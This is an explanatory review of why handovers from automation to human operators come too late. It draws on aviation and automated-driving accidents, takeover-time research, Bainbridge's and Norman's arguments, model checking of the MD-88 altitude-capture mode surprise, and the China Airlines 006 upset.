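# Late handovers from automation to human operators: what accidents, experiments and safety rules show

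## What makes a handover late

In a handover, automation passes a control task to a person. The handover is late if the person has too little time to notice the change, understand it and act. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus cruising over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected with an alarm, as its specification required. The pilots never regained control, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

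Comparable accidents have happened on ships, at air-defence consoles and in cars. In each case, the automation worked as specified, reached its limits, and left the rest to someone who was not ready. Human factors, the field that studies such accidents, took much of its vocabulary from aviation and control engineering, and some of its terms have more than one meaning.

### Watching a machine work

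Airline pilots spend most of a flight in supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task and a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (1984) drew this as two nested loops. A computer reads the sensors and operates the controls in the inner loop, while a person reads displays and sets the computer's goals in the outer one. Sheridan lists the person's tasks as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening in emergencies and learning from experience. The person can often plan and instruct at their own pace, but has to discover failures and intervene at the pace of the aircraft or car. To do so, they rely on what Sheridan calls a mental model, their internal picture of the process and its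 state, which may be out of date or wrong.

Every automatic system has operating limits, the conditions it is designed to work in. For an autopilot these include valid airspeed data, and for a car they may include the type of road, the speed, the weather and visible lane markings. The standards body SAE International grades driving automation by how the system and the driver divide the work. *Do you trust me?*, a study of how drivers respond to automatic evasive manoeuvres, describes the two grades that matter most for handovers. At Level 2, partial driving automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver constantly watches the road and stays ready to take over. At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving within its limits and the driver may look away, but must take over when the system issues a request. A Level 2 driver therefore has to notice any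 limit the car has missed, while a Level 3 car has to detect the limit itself, early enough for the driver to take over.

A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it behaves and what a given command does. In one mode, an aircraft's automatic throttle holds the speed the pilot has selected; in another, it leaves the thrust levers where they are. Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode the automation is in and the mode the operator believes it is in. Cars have modes too, and *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) points out that either the driver or the system can change the mode during a journey. How much watching the driver must do changes with the mode.

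Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. In a 1995 definition that the field still uses, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley split it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver may see that a steering symbol has turned grey without knowing that the car has stopped steering, or may know this without foreseeing that the car will cross the line at the next bend.

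An operator is out of the loop when they have lost track of a process because a machine has been running it. Merat and colleagues found one of the earliest uses of the phrase in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent, which describes a computer directing aircraft without the controller. Their group of specialists from universities, government and carmakers in Europe, North America and Japan disagreed about what "the loop" was. Some writers use it to mean physical control, and others use it to mean attention. The group settled on a definition that uses both. A driver is in the loop when controlling the vehicle and monitoring the situation, on the loop when only monitoring, and out of the loop when not monitoring, whether or not they are steering. These three states are points on a continuum.

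That definition is wider than the usual one because it includes drivers who daydream in ordinary cars. The narrower definition is enough for handovers, and it applies well beyond driving. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, describe the same problem in automated systems generally, including cockpits and power plants. They say that people whose role has been reduced to monitoring may find it hard to understand the system, or to take back manual control, when it does something unexpected.

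### Three forms of handover

An announced handover comes with a signal meant to reach the person wherever they are looking. For example, a horn sounds when an autopilot disconnects, or a Level 3 car issues a takeover request. The person may still misread the situation, but they know a handover is taking place.

In a silent handover, the machine stops doing part of the task and the only signal is a change in an indicator. For example, a car may stop steering when the lane markings fade but keep controlling its speed, while a green icon turns grey. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, a study of displays for partially automated cars, uses "suspension" for the moment when the system reaches a limit and starts passing control to the driver, who then has to switch from monitoring to controlling. Whether a suspension is announced or silent depends almost entirely on the display, though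 a soft chime in a noisy cabin falls somewhere between the two.

An assumed handover has no such moment, because the machine never acts and the designers expected the person to notice when to take over. For example, a Level 2 car approaches a stationary lorry that its sensors have not picked out and keeps to its set speed. No software state changes, so there is nothing for a display to show. The driver has been responsible for braking throughout, even though the car has done all of it for the previous two hours.

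The difference matters for remedies, because automation can announce only those limits that it can detect. Automatic fallback, a safe action that the machine performs itself if nobody takes over, also depends on detection, so it does not help with the lorry that the sensors missed. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* describes such a fallback for a highly automated car. Software monitors the health of the sensors and estimates how close the car is to its operating limits. It slows the car down or reroutes it when trouble appears, and brings it to a minimum-risk stop if normal operation cannot resume. If the driver fails to respond, the car therefore ends up stopped, which may be dangerous in a live traffic lane but is usually less dangerous than a collision at full speed.

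### The timing condition

Lateness is a comparison of two durations. One runs from the first usable sign that a person must act to the harm that follows if nobody does. A sign is usable if the person can perceive it and can tell from it that action is necessary. The other duration is the sum of everything that has to happen in between:

*time available ≥ noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + the vehicle's own response*

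The first four terms on the right add up to the time the person needs, and the last is the vehicle's response time. The time budget is the time available minus the vehicle's response time. It runs from the first usable sign to the last moment when action can still work. A handover is late if the person needs more time than this budget allows.

If a car travelling at 32 m/s (115 km/h) brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 73 m to stop. This distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, or 32² / (2 × 7). If the driver takes 2.5 s to start braking after an alert, the car covers another 80 m in that time. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver must therefore be alerted about 153 m away from it, 4.8 s before the car would hit it without braking. The driver's time budget is only 2.5 s of that, because the other 2.3 s is the time the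 car would take to cover its 73 m braking distance at full speed.

The same formula gives the outcome for other alerts, and for a slower driver who takes 4 s to respond.

| Alert before unbraked impact | Distance to obstacle | Driver who responds in 2.5 s | Driver who responds in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 64 m | hits at 32 m/s, before braking starts | hits at 32 m/s |
| 3 s | 96 m | hits at 28 m/s | hits at 32 m/s |
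| 4 s | 128 m | hits at 19 m/s | hits at 32 m/s, just as braking starts |
| 4.8 s | 153 m | stops just short | hits at 26 m/s |
| 6.3 s | 201 m | stops with 48 m to spare | stops just short |

An alert 2 s before impact comes too late for either driver to stop. Even a driver who braked instantly would hit the obstacle at about 11 m/s. Swerving may need less room, but it is only safe if the next lane is free, and checking that also takes time.

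An assumed handover leaves the driver less time, because the first sign may be that something fails to happen. If the car normally slows for traffic at a comfortable 3 m/s², it would start braking 171 m from the obstacle. A driver who has learned to expect this and waits to see it then has about half a second before the 2.5 s response must begin. If the car normally brakes a little later and harder, at 4 m/s², braking should start at 128 m, and a driver who waits until then is too late to prevent the crash. Both driver and car may therefore behave normally until the crash is unavoidable.

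Drivers' response times vary, though the example treats them as fixed. Takeover time is how long a person takes to resume control after a request or, if there is no request, after noticing the need. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers in conditionally automated cars. When there is a request, Liang and colleagues measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, which researchers usually detect as more than 2 degrees of steering or more than 10% of brake-pedal travel. This excludes the manoeuvre that follows. Takeover times in the reviewed articles average about 2.7 s, but some drivers take much longer, so a time budget that suits the average driver will be too short for many others.

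Nuclear safety analysts compare the time an operator needs with the time available before undesired consequences occur, and treat the comparison as a probability. As part of checking its method for analysing operators' errors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid a national laboratory to study how to estimate the chance that an operator needs more time than is available.

Designers face the problem before they know who will be driving. Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict the driver's takeover time and add a buffer. They count the time budget up to the system's limit, as most simulator studies do, so in their figures the buffer has to cover the braking or lane change. In the example above, the minimum buffer would be 2.3 s, with no margin for a wet road. If the buffer is very long, drivers may take the early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The review found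 that outcomes improve as the budget grows past the takeover time, then decline once it becomes needlessly long.

### Working as designed

Automation works as designed when it meets its specification, even if a sensor feeding it has failed or the outcome is a disaster. The autopilot on Flight 447 fits this definition. A maintenance engineer would call an aircraft with iced-up probes broken, but the autopilot itself had no fault to repair. Engineers had decided long before the flight that the autopilot should hand control to the pilots if it lost reliable airspeed data, and it did. A sensor that fails undetected is a harder case. If the specification let the automation act on a single sensor, and it acted on a false reading from that sensor, it still worked as designed, but the design was bad.

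Known limitations cause a different kind of dispute. If a car's manual says the system may not brake for stationary vehicles and the car then fails to brake for one, the manufacturer can point to the warning. Merat and colleagues say manufacturers have "a right and a duty" to specify how people should use a driving feature, and researchers should find out where people use it differently in practice. They list possible reasons for the difference: poor customer literature or marketing, a design that invites the wrong use, and drivers' mistaken expectations. The manual is good evidence of what the manufacturer specified, but it takes experiments and service records to show whether an ordinary driver could do it for hours on end and within the time budget.

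"Worked as designed" has also been used to blame people. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes a recurring pattern after failures in aviation, industry, transport and medicine, including accidents involving pilots and automation. Interested parties blame erratic individuals for undermining a system that otherwise worked as designed, and the search for causes tends to stop there. In the sense defined above, the phrase does not imply that the operator was at fault. It rules out a malfunction of the automation but leaves open whether the design gave the operator a fair chance.

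### Malfunction and automation bias

In the talk slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens sorts automation failures into hardware faults, software faults, and cases in which the automation does not perform as the person expects because the person has the wrong mental model of it. Late handovers from working automation belong mostly in the last group. If a software bug makes an autopilot dive, the crew may also have too little time, but the first thing to fix is the bug. The groups can overlap, since a hardware fault in one component can trigger a correct handover in another.

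Automation bias is a different problem from a late handover, although the two often occur in the same accident. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. The paper divides this bias into errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect directions from the automation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because it gave no alert. Errors of commission are automation bias in the narrow sense, and they can happen without time pressure. In one of the paper's cases, the British Post Office's faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. People trusted its figures despite strong evidence against them, and the case involved no handover of control.

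The second kind, an error of omission, is harder to separate because from the outside it looks exactly like a failed assumed handover. In both, no alert came and the person did nothing. Kahn and colleagues would look at the person's trust in the system, the system's design and the organisation's rules. Under the timing condition, we first have to ask whether someone with reasonable trust and normal attention would have had time to act. If not, training drivers to be more sceptical will help little, and the remedy has to be an earlier sign, a slower vehicle or an automatic fallback. If so, over-reliance becomes a serious possibility.

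Several kinds of evidence help explain what makes a handover late, and each has limits. Formal models can show that a design permits a silent handover or mode confusion, but not how often either happens in use. Accident investigations reconstruct single events, sometimes to the second, but leave out the handovers that went well. Experiments measure how long people take to respond and let researchers vary one condition at a time, but usually in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Records of ordinary service cover far more hours in far less detail, and they depend on what operators and manufacturers choose or have to report. Design and certification documents are the only record engineers made beforehand of what they expected the person to do, and sometimes of how many seconds they allowed for it.

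## Theory and formal models of why handovers fail

The timing condition defines a late handover but does not explain why people so often need more time than they have. One explanation is that their skill and knowledge fade while a machine does the work. Another is that the machine can hide what they need to know. Both explanations had been published by the end of the 1980s. In the 1990s, engineers and computer scientists formalized part of the second explanation, using programs to search a design for situations where the operator would be wrong about what the machine will do.

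### What automation leaves to people

Lisanne Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) discusses process industries such as chemicals and power, with some examples from aircraft. Strauch's 2017 tribute of the same title found that 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016.

The argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates every task that the designer can work out how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody chose with a person in mind. These nearly always include checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

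This premise describes how designers work, and Bainbridge cites no survey to support it. She adds that designers' own errors cause many operating problems, but says that people who had collected the figures were reluctant to publish them. Some later evidence from software suggests that the leftover tasks are real. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched a collection of more than 10,000 incident reports and analysed 189 in which automation played a part. People had to intervene in 75% of them. The share among all problems is probably lower, because engineers are less likely to write up a problem that the automation fixed.

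The next premise is that manual skill fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies of plant operators moving a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly in a few actions, while inexperienced operators made the output swing above and below the target. She infers that an experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become an inexperienced one. This empirical claim is plausible, but the studies compared two groups and did not follow anyone losing practice. If she is right, rusty operators also take longer to understand the problem, because when the process swings after they take over, they cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own corrections are causing it.

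She argues that operators' knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. In 1983, former manual operators monitored many of the automated plants, and she reports a concern that these plants depended on skills the next generation would not have. This prediction is testable, but she had no data on that next generation.

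Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge describes this knowledge as a set of predictions and decisions about what will happen next, which takes time to build up. An operator who has to take over at once has only minimal information to act on. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. This shows that experienced people thought the preparation worthwhile, but not how little they could have managed with. A road is easier to take in than a refinery, but the driver in the earlier example had a time budget of only 2.5 s.

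The premise about monitoring has the most direct experimental support. Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Automatic alarms therefore have to monitor the system, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, she says, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automatic one. Researchers have since tested the same contrast in cockpits and cars.

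However, operators who monitor automation are not always passive. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 52 articles from the journal *Human Factors*, cites a laboratory experiment in which people felt they contributed too little when the automation was far better than they were. Such people may intervene more often than necessary.

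If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This argument does not depend on experiments. It holds where the machine is better than the person at the whole task, but is weaker for a partially automated car, whose driver can often see a lorry that the car's sensors have missed.

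The conclusion also follows partly from logic. Operators usually have to take over because something is wrong, so the situation is unusual and demands more skill than normal. But the automation has been doing all the routine work on which they could have practised. This applies whenever the automation reaches a limit, but not to planned handovers, such as when a pilot chooses to land by hand on a clear day.

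Some of the evidence Bainbridge reports complicates her case. In one pair of experiments, people performed better under manual control when they had a single task, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot said they planned less in abnormal environmental conditions but more in aircraft emergencies, perhaps because they no longer had to fly at the same time. Automation can therefore improve a person's understanding of a situation if they use the attention it frees to think about that situation.

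Her remedies depend on how much time there is. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, it should stop automatically. If it can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual response is acceptable. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If that is impossible and the cost of failure is unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. In between, operators can gain time with responses they have practised very often on a realistic simulator. By this standard, a car approaching a stationary lorry at 115 km/h needs an automatic response.

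### Too much automation or too little feedback

Donald Norman (1989) agreed with much of this, but in *The "Problem" of Automation*, which the Royal Society published in 1990, he argued that automation causes trouble because it gives people too little feedback. He saw removing automation as only one possible cure.

One of its cases is a 1987 report from the captain of a three-engined airliner. At 35,000 ft the second officer noticed that the fuel in tank 3 was dropping, although all three engines were drawing from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the first officer disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll. Fuel was pouring out of one wing, and the autopilot had been correcting for an imbalance of about 2,000 lb between the two sides.

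The wheel had been turning slowly in front of two pilots, so the information was available, but people cannot always use a sign they can see. When Norman took part in an informal repeat of the incident in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed the wheel turning, even though he had read the report.

In another case, which involved no automation, a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, and possibly died, during the approach. The first officer made the required calls and got no answer, but this captain rarely answered. Norman quotes accident investigators on a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot needed between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem. This is good evidence that a silent human partner can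 cause the same kind of failure as silent automation, but it does not show that feedback would be enough to prevent it.

Norman imagines a captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot, and the aircraft then slowly becoming unbalanced. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more. An autopilot gives no such report, because it can do its job without one and its designers had no reason to add it. Norman concludes that automation was at an awkward intermediate level, able to take over the work but unable to handle every problem or report its own difficulties. Programming a warning for an unusual wheel position would be easy. But the next problem would involve some other system, and a separate alarm for each possibility would overwhelm the crew.

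Bainbridge had already made part of this point when she warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She and Norman differ more over the remedy. Feedback gives operators a usable sign of failure earlier, and so more time to respond, but it does not restore the skill they need to act on that sign. Bainbridge also doubted that operators would watch an extra display if the automation hardly ever failed. In a later essay on automated cars, Norman summarises his earlier article as a warning that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because supervisors become complacent. That summary is closer to Bainbridge's premise about monitoring than to his original argument about feedback.

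### Mode errors and hidden trouble

Psychologists first studied mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, where a user typed a command that would have been right in one mode while the device was in another. These devices changed only when the user did something, and the mistake was usually obvious at once.

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this account no longer fitted aircraft. A flight management system, the computer that can fly a programmed route from take-off to landing, offered pilots at least five ways to change altitude. It also changed modes by itself, for example on reaching a programmed altitude or to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe condition, so pilots could end up in the wrong mode without doing anything. They use "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what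 it will do next.

Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 airline pilots understood their aircraft's automation in a simulator. During an aborted take-off, 65% did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling thrust, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, 15% of these pilots could describe the modes that had been active, but they had not used that knowledge during the take-off. Only four of the 20 managed the automation completely correctly, and one of the four said he was just following the standard procedure. About half did not know what the automation would do if it lost the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. The flight was designed to expose gaps like these, so the results show that qualified pilots could have them, but not how often such errors happen in service.

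*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reviews this and later work and finds that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the operator's mental model has gaps, and feedback is weak. Crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the mode display, such as when it flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then the deviation has begun and the crew has lost some of the time available to respond.

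The same paper describes how automation can hide a worsening problem. If ice builds up on one wing or an engine loses power, the autopilot may hold the aircraft steady until it can no longer compensate. The crew then takes over late, when the aircraft is already hard to control, which the paper calls a "bumpy transfer of control". The paper recommends warnings that build up gradually as the automation approaches its limits, because an alarm with a single threshold tends to come too early or too late. But designers would have to decide what counts as an extreme correction in each situation, and a sound that played whenever the autopilot adjusted the trim would soon annoy the crew.

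The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reports Sarter and Woods's distinction between autonomy, which is how much the automation does after an initial instruction, and authority, which is its power to act in ways that the operator cannot override. Observability is a separate property, which Woods and Sarter define as the mental work a person must do to get meaning from the available data. In the fuel leak, the data were available but observability was poor. If designers increase a system's autonomy without making it more observable, silent handovers become more likely.

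### Comparing a machine with a belief

Accounts like these explain surprises after they happen, but analysts can also use formal analysis to look for them in the design. They first describe the machine as a set of states, with rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. An event may be an operator's action, such as pressing a button, or a change in the aircraft's situation, such as reaching an altitude.

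The analyst then writes a second, smaller model of what the operator believes. It leaves out details that the operator does not need or does not know about. Both models receive the same events in the same order, and the analyst states what it means for them to agree. If *m* is the state of the machine, *b* is the operator's belief, and *f*(*m*) is what the operator ought to believe when the machine is in state *m*, the condition is:

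*for every combination (m, b) that the two models can reach, b = f(m)*

A program then starts from the initial state, applies every possible event, records each new combination and repeats this until it finds no more. If a combination breaks the condition, the program prints the sequence of events that led to it. This exhaustive search is a form of model checking, which engineers also use to find faults in computer hardware. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) compares it with simulator trials. Test pilots behave much more like real pilots than a simple model does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, while the program tries all of them.

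### The MD-88 altitude capture

Rushby applied the method to an incident Everett Palmer had described from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators.

The MD-88 autopilot's pitch mode determines whether and how the aircraft climbs. In vertical speed mode it climbs at a set rate, in airspeed mode it climbs at whatever rate keeps a set speed, and in altitude hold it stays level. The pilot can also arm altitude capture, which makes the aircraft level off at a selected altitude. If capture is not armed, the aircraft keeps climbing. If it is armed, the autopilot switches itself to a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, as the aircraft nears the selected altitude. The autopilot disarms capture at the same moment, because ALT CAP now controls the level-off and makes it smooth.

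The crew in the simulator had levelled off at 2,100 ft and received clearance to climb to 5,000 ft. The captain set 5,000 ft, which armed altitude capture, and started the climb in vertical speed mode at about 2,000 ft per minute. Passing 4,000 ft, he selected airspeed mode. Three seconds later the autopilot switched to altitude capture mode (ALT CAP) and disarmed capture. A tenth of a second later, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 ft per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode with nothing set to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed 5,000 ft the captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and he levelled it off at about 5,500 ft.

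Rushby's model of the machine has two variables: the pitch mode, which can take four values, and whether capture is armed. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold at any time, which changes only the pitch mode. Pressing the capture button switches capture between armed and disarmed. When the aircraft nears the selected altitude with capture armed, the pitch mode changes to ALT CAP and capture is disarmed. When the aircraft reaches that altitude, the pitch mode changes from ALT CAP to altitude hold.

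The pilot's belief has only one variable, whether the aircraft will level off at the selected altitude. It changes when the pilot presses the capture button, and it returns to "no" when the aircraft arrives. It does not change when the aircraft gets close, since a pilot could reasonably regard ALT CAP as a detail of how capture works. The machine will really level off if capture is armed or the pitch mode is ALT CAP, so the condition is:

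*pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP)*

The search took 0.24 seconds on a 1990s desktop computer and found a violation after three events.

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects to level off | Aircraft will level off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
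| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | **No** |

This is the simulator sequence without the irrelevant steps. Disarming capture does no harm at first, because ALT CAP will still level the aircraft off. But when the pilot changes the climb mode, which would have been harmless moments earlier, the job of stopping at 5,000 ft silently passes to the pilot. The only sign that this surprise is possible is that the letters ALT disappear from a small window on the mode display.

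The model leaves out the timing in Palmer's account. The captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode changed. Nobody can read a display and respond that quickly, so he must have decided to turn it before the change. A better display could not have prevented that action, but it could have helped him recover. The aircraft had roughly 900 ft left to climb, which takes about 14 s at 4,000 ft per minute. He had less time than that to recover because the aircraft also needed time to level off.

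### Repairing the design

Palmer and Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, had already analysed the incident by hand and proposed a repair. In their version, capture stays armed until the aircraft is holding the selected altitude, so changing the climb mode before then does not cancel it. Rushby put the repair into his model and ran the search again.

The program then found that if the pilot armed capture and then selected altitude hold, the repaired autopilot disarmed capture while the pilot still expected it to work. Rushby changed the rule so that altitude hold suspended capture without cancelling it. The next search found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during ALT CAP would think they had cancelled the levelling-off, although the aircraft would still level off. Rushby then made the button do nothing during ALT CAP, and the program reported no errors. The final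 design could reach seven of the 16 possible combinations of four pitch modes and two yes-or-no variables.

That last result depends on the generous assumption that the pilot knows pressing the button during ALT CAP has no effect. In the final model, the press changes neither the autopilot's state nor the pilot's belief about it. A pilot who thought the press had worked would still be surprised. Leveson and Palmer had also warned that their repair might make the autopilot switch rapidly back and forth between modes near the selected altitude. The search would not report this because Rushby's condition covers only whether the pilot and the machine agree.

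Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can reverse the pilot's belief at any time, and the search then found many errors. When he added a light showing whether capture is armed and had the pilot check it before every action, the search found no more errors after any of the pilot's actions. The light works in the model because the pilot always looks at it, but Woods and Sarter found that real crews generally do not discover such problems from displays of what the automation is doing.

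### Other criteria for a confusing design

Leveson's group began with a list of design features that tend to cause mode confusion. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, lists six: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, mode changes that the operator did not command, poor feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. An analyst can look for these in a specification without working out what a pilot believes, but the group concluded from its work on the MD-88 case that it also needed a simple model of the user's view.

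In an example from Rodriguez and colleagues, a flight management system is descending when the speed rises above a limit. The system levels the aircraft off, then resumes the descent once the speed is 3 knots below the limit. A message about the speed appears and disappears, but the mode display never changes. They also found an inconsistency between two similar messages. "Add drag" requires the pilot to use the speed brakes, while "reduce drag" requires no action, because the system will add thrust if the speed keeps falling. They based the example on a pilot's guide to the MD-11 but invented many of the details, so it illustrates the method and is not evidence about that aircraft.

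Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, combine a model of the machine with a model of the user, much as Rushby does, but they mark some events as unobservable by the user. They search the combined model for error states, in which the user's model no longer matches the machine, and for blocking states, in which the machine can respond to an event in a way the user's model does not include. In their small worked example, the machine has five states and the user's model has three. A user's model can leave out some internal states, since nobody can fly an aircraft while thinking about all of them, but it must keep any difference that affects what the user should do.

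Other researchers have applied such checks to cars. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 52 transitions in which a system might not communicate its state properly to the driver. It also reports 23 in which the specification allowed more than one behaviour, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that acted differently. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts STPA, a broader method of hazard analysis, to the same problem.

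### What operators believe and how fast they recover

Every result of this kind applies to a model. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review of the field by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes the technique as proving that an "appropriately scaled" model does or does not have a desired property. Rushby says he has no idea whether his rules match the real autopilot.

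The model of the pilot's beliefs is harder to check than the model of the machine. If the captain had known that ALT CAP disarms capture, and that changing the climb mode then cancels the levelling-off, his beliefs would have matched the machine's behaviour and the same search would have found no surprise. His remark that capture "didn't arm" suggests that he did not understand what had happened, but it is only one remark. Rushby replies that an analyst looking for bad designs needs to know only what a pilot could plausibly think, not what a particular pilot does think. That justifies investigating any surprise the search finds, but the search may still miss some, because a pilot may hold a belief that nobody thought to model.

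In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected actions by aircraft automation. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event, so no single model of "the pilot" fits both ends of the range. Explaining an event is also easier than using that knowledge in flight, as the pilots in the aborted take-off showed.

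The errors in the repaired design are better evidence than the MD-88 surprise that the method can find unknown problems. Campos and Harrison (2001) point out that both Leveson and Palmer's analysis and Rushby's were retrospective and drew on experience from flight simulations. The MD-88 surprise was therefore already known. In the repaired design, the search found the altitude-hold problem after two experts had examined the design by hand and had not reported it.

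Finally, the MD-88 model does not include time. It would produce the same three-event sequence whether the pilot had 14 seconds or 14 minutes to recover, so it can identify a silent handover but cannot show that the handover is late. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with a simulation that includes time. Such a simulation can show how far an aircraft will climb before a pilot reacts, but someone first has to measure how long real pilots take to react.

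## Aircraft automation that compensated and then let go

Investigators can use flight recorder data on an aircraft's speed, attitude and control positions to work out the times that the MD-88 model left out: when a problem began, when the autopilot disconnected and how long the crew had afterwards. On China Airlines 006, Comair 3272 and Air Algérie 5017, the autopilot was already correcting for a growing problem when it reached its limits. But Air France 447 was flying almost normally when its autopilot disconnected, and most of the danger developed in the next minute.

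### How an autopilot hides a problem

An autopilot compares what the aircraft is doing with a target, such as level wings, and moves the controls to remove any difference. In Woods and Sarter's example of ice on one wing, it turns the control wheel away from the iced side, and further as more ice forms, so the wings stay level:

*roll that the crew sees = disturbance − correction = 0, as long as the correction is below its limit*

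The attitude display shows only the result of the autopilot's corrections. The crew has to look at the position of the wheel to know how close the autopilot is to its limit, as the captain eventually did in Norman's fuel-leak case.

In a made-up example, the autopilot can turn the wheel by up to 20 degrees and the ice requires another 10 degrees every minute, so the autopilot reaches its limit after two minutes. A pilot flying by hand might notice the steady pull at 5 degrees, after 30 seconds, and would then have 90 seconds to respond before that limit. A pilot watching only the attitude display gets no sign of the problem before the limit, and so loses those 90 seconds. When the autopilot then disconnects, it stops holding the wheel, and the whole disturbance acts on the aircraft at once.

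An autopilot can hide a loss of speed in a similar way. To stay at one altitude, an aircraft needs lift equal to its weight:

*lift = k × lift coefficient × airspeed²*

Here *k* depends on the size of the wing and the density of the air. The lift coefficient grows with the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the aircraft slows, an autopilot holding altitude raises the nose to increase this angle, and the altimeter hardly moves. This works until the wing stalls, which means that air no longer flows smoothly over it and much of the lift disappears. A pilot can recover from a stall only by lowering the nose.

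### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 ft, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, when the outermost engine on its right wing lost power. The remaining engines pushed the nose to the right, which made the right wing drop. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot on this aircraft controlled roll only through surfaces on the wings, so it turned the control wheel left and kept the wings nearly level. It also held altitude, although three engines could not maintain the aircraft's speed at that height.

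The captain was watching the falling airspeed while the crew tried to restart the engine, and he did not use the rudder. As the aircraft slowed, the wing surfaces became less effective and the autopilot reached the limit of the correction it could apply. When the captain disconnected it to lower the nose faster, the aircraft had already rolled more than 60 degrees to the right. This agrees with investigators' early statement, reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), that the descent began with the autopilot engaged. The handover was silent because the autopilot had lost control of the roll before anyone switched it off.

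The aircraft turned nearly upside down and fell through cloud with its nose more than 60 degrees below the horizon. The captain regained control at 9,500 ft, after the aircraft had left the cloud and he could see the horizon. By then it had lost large parts of its tail. The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* gives a peak load of 5.1 times gravity. Only two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

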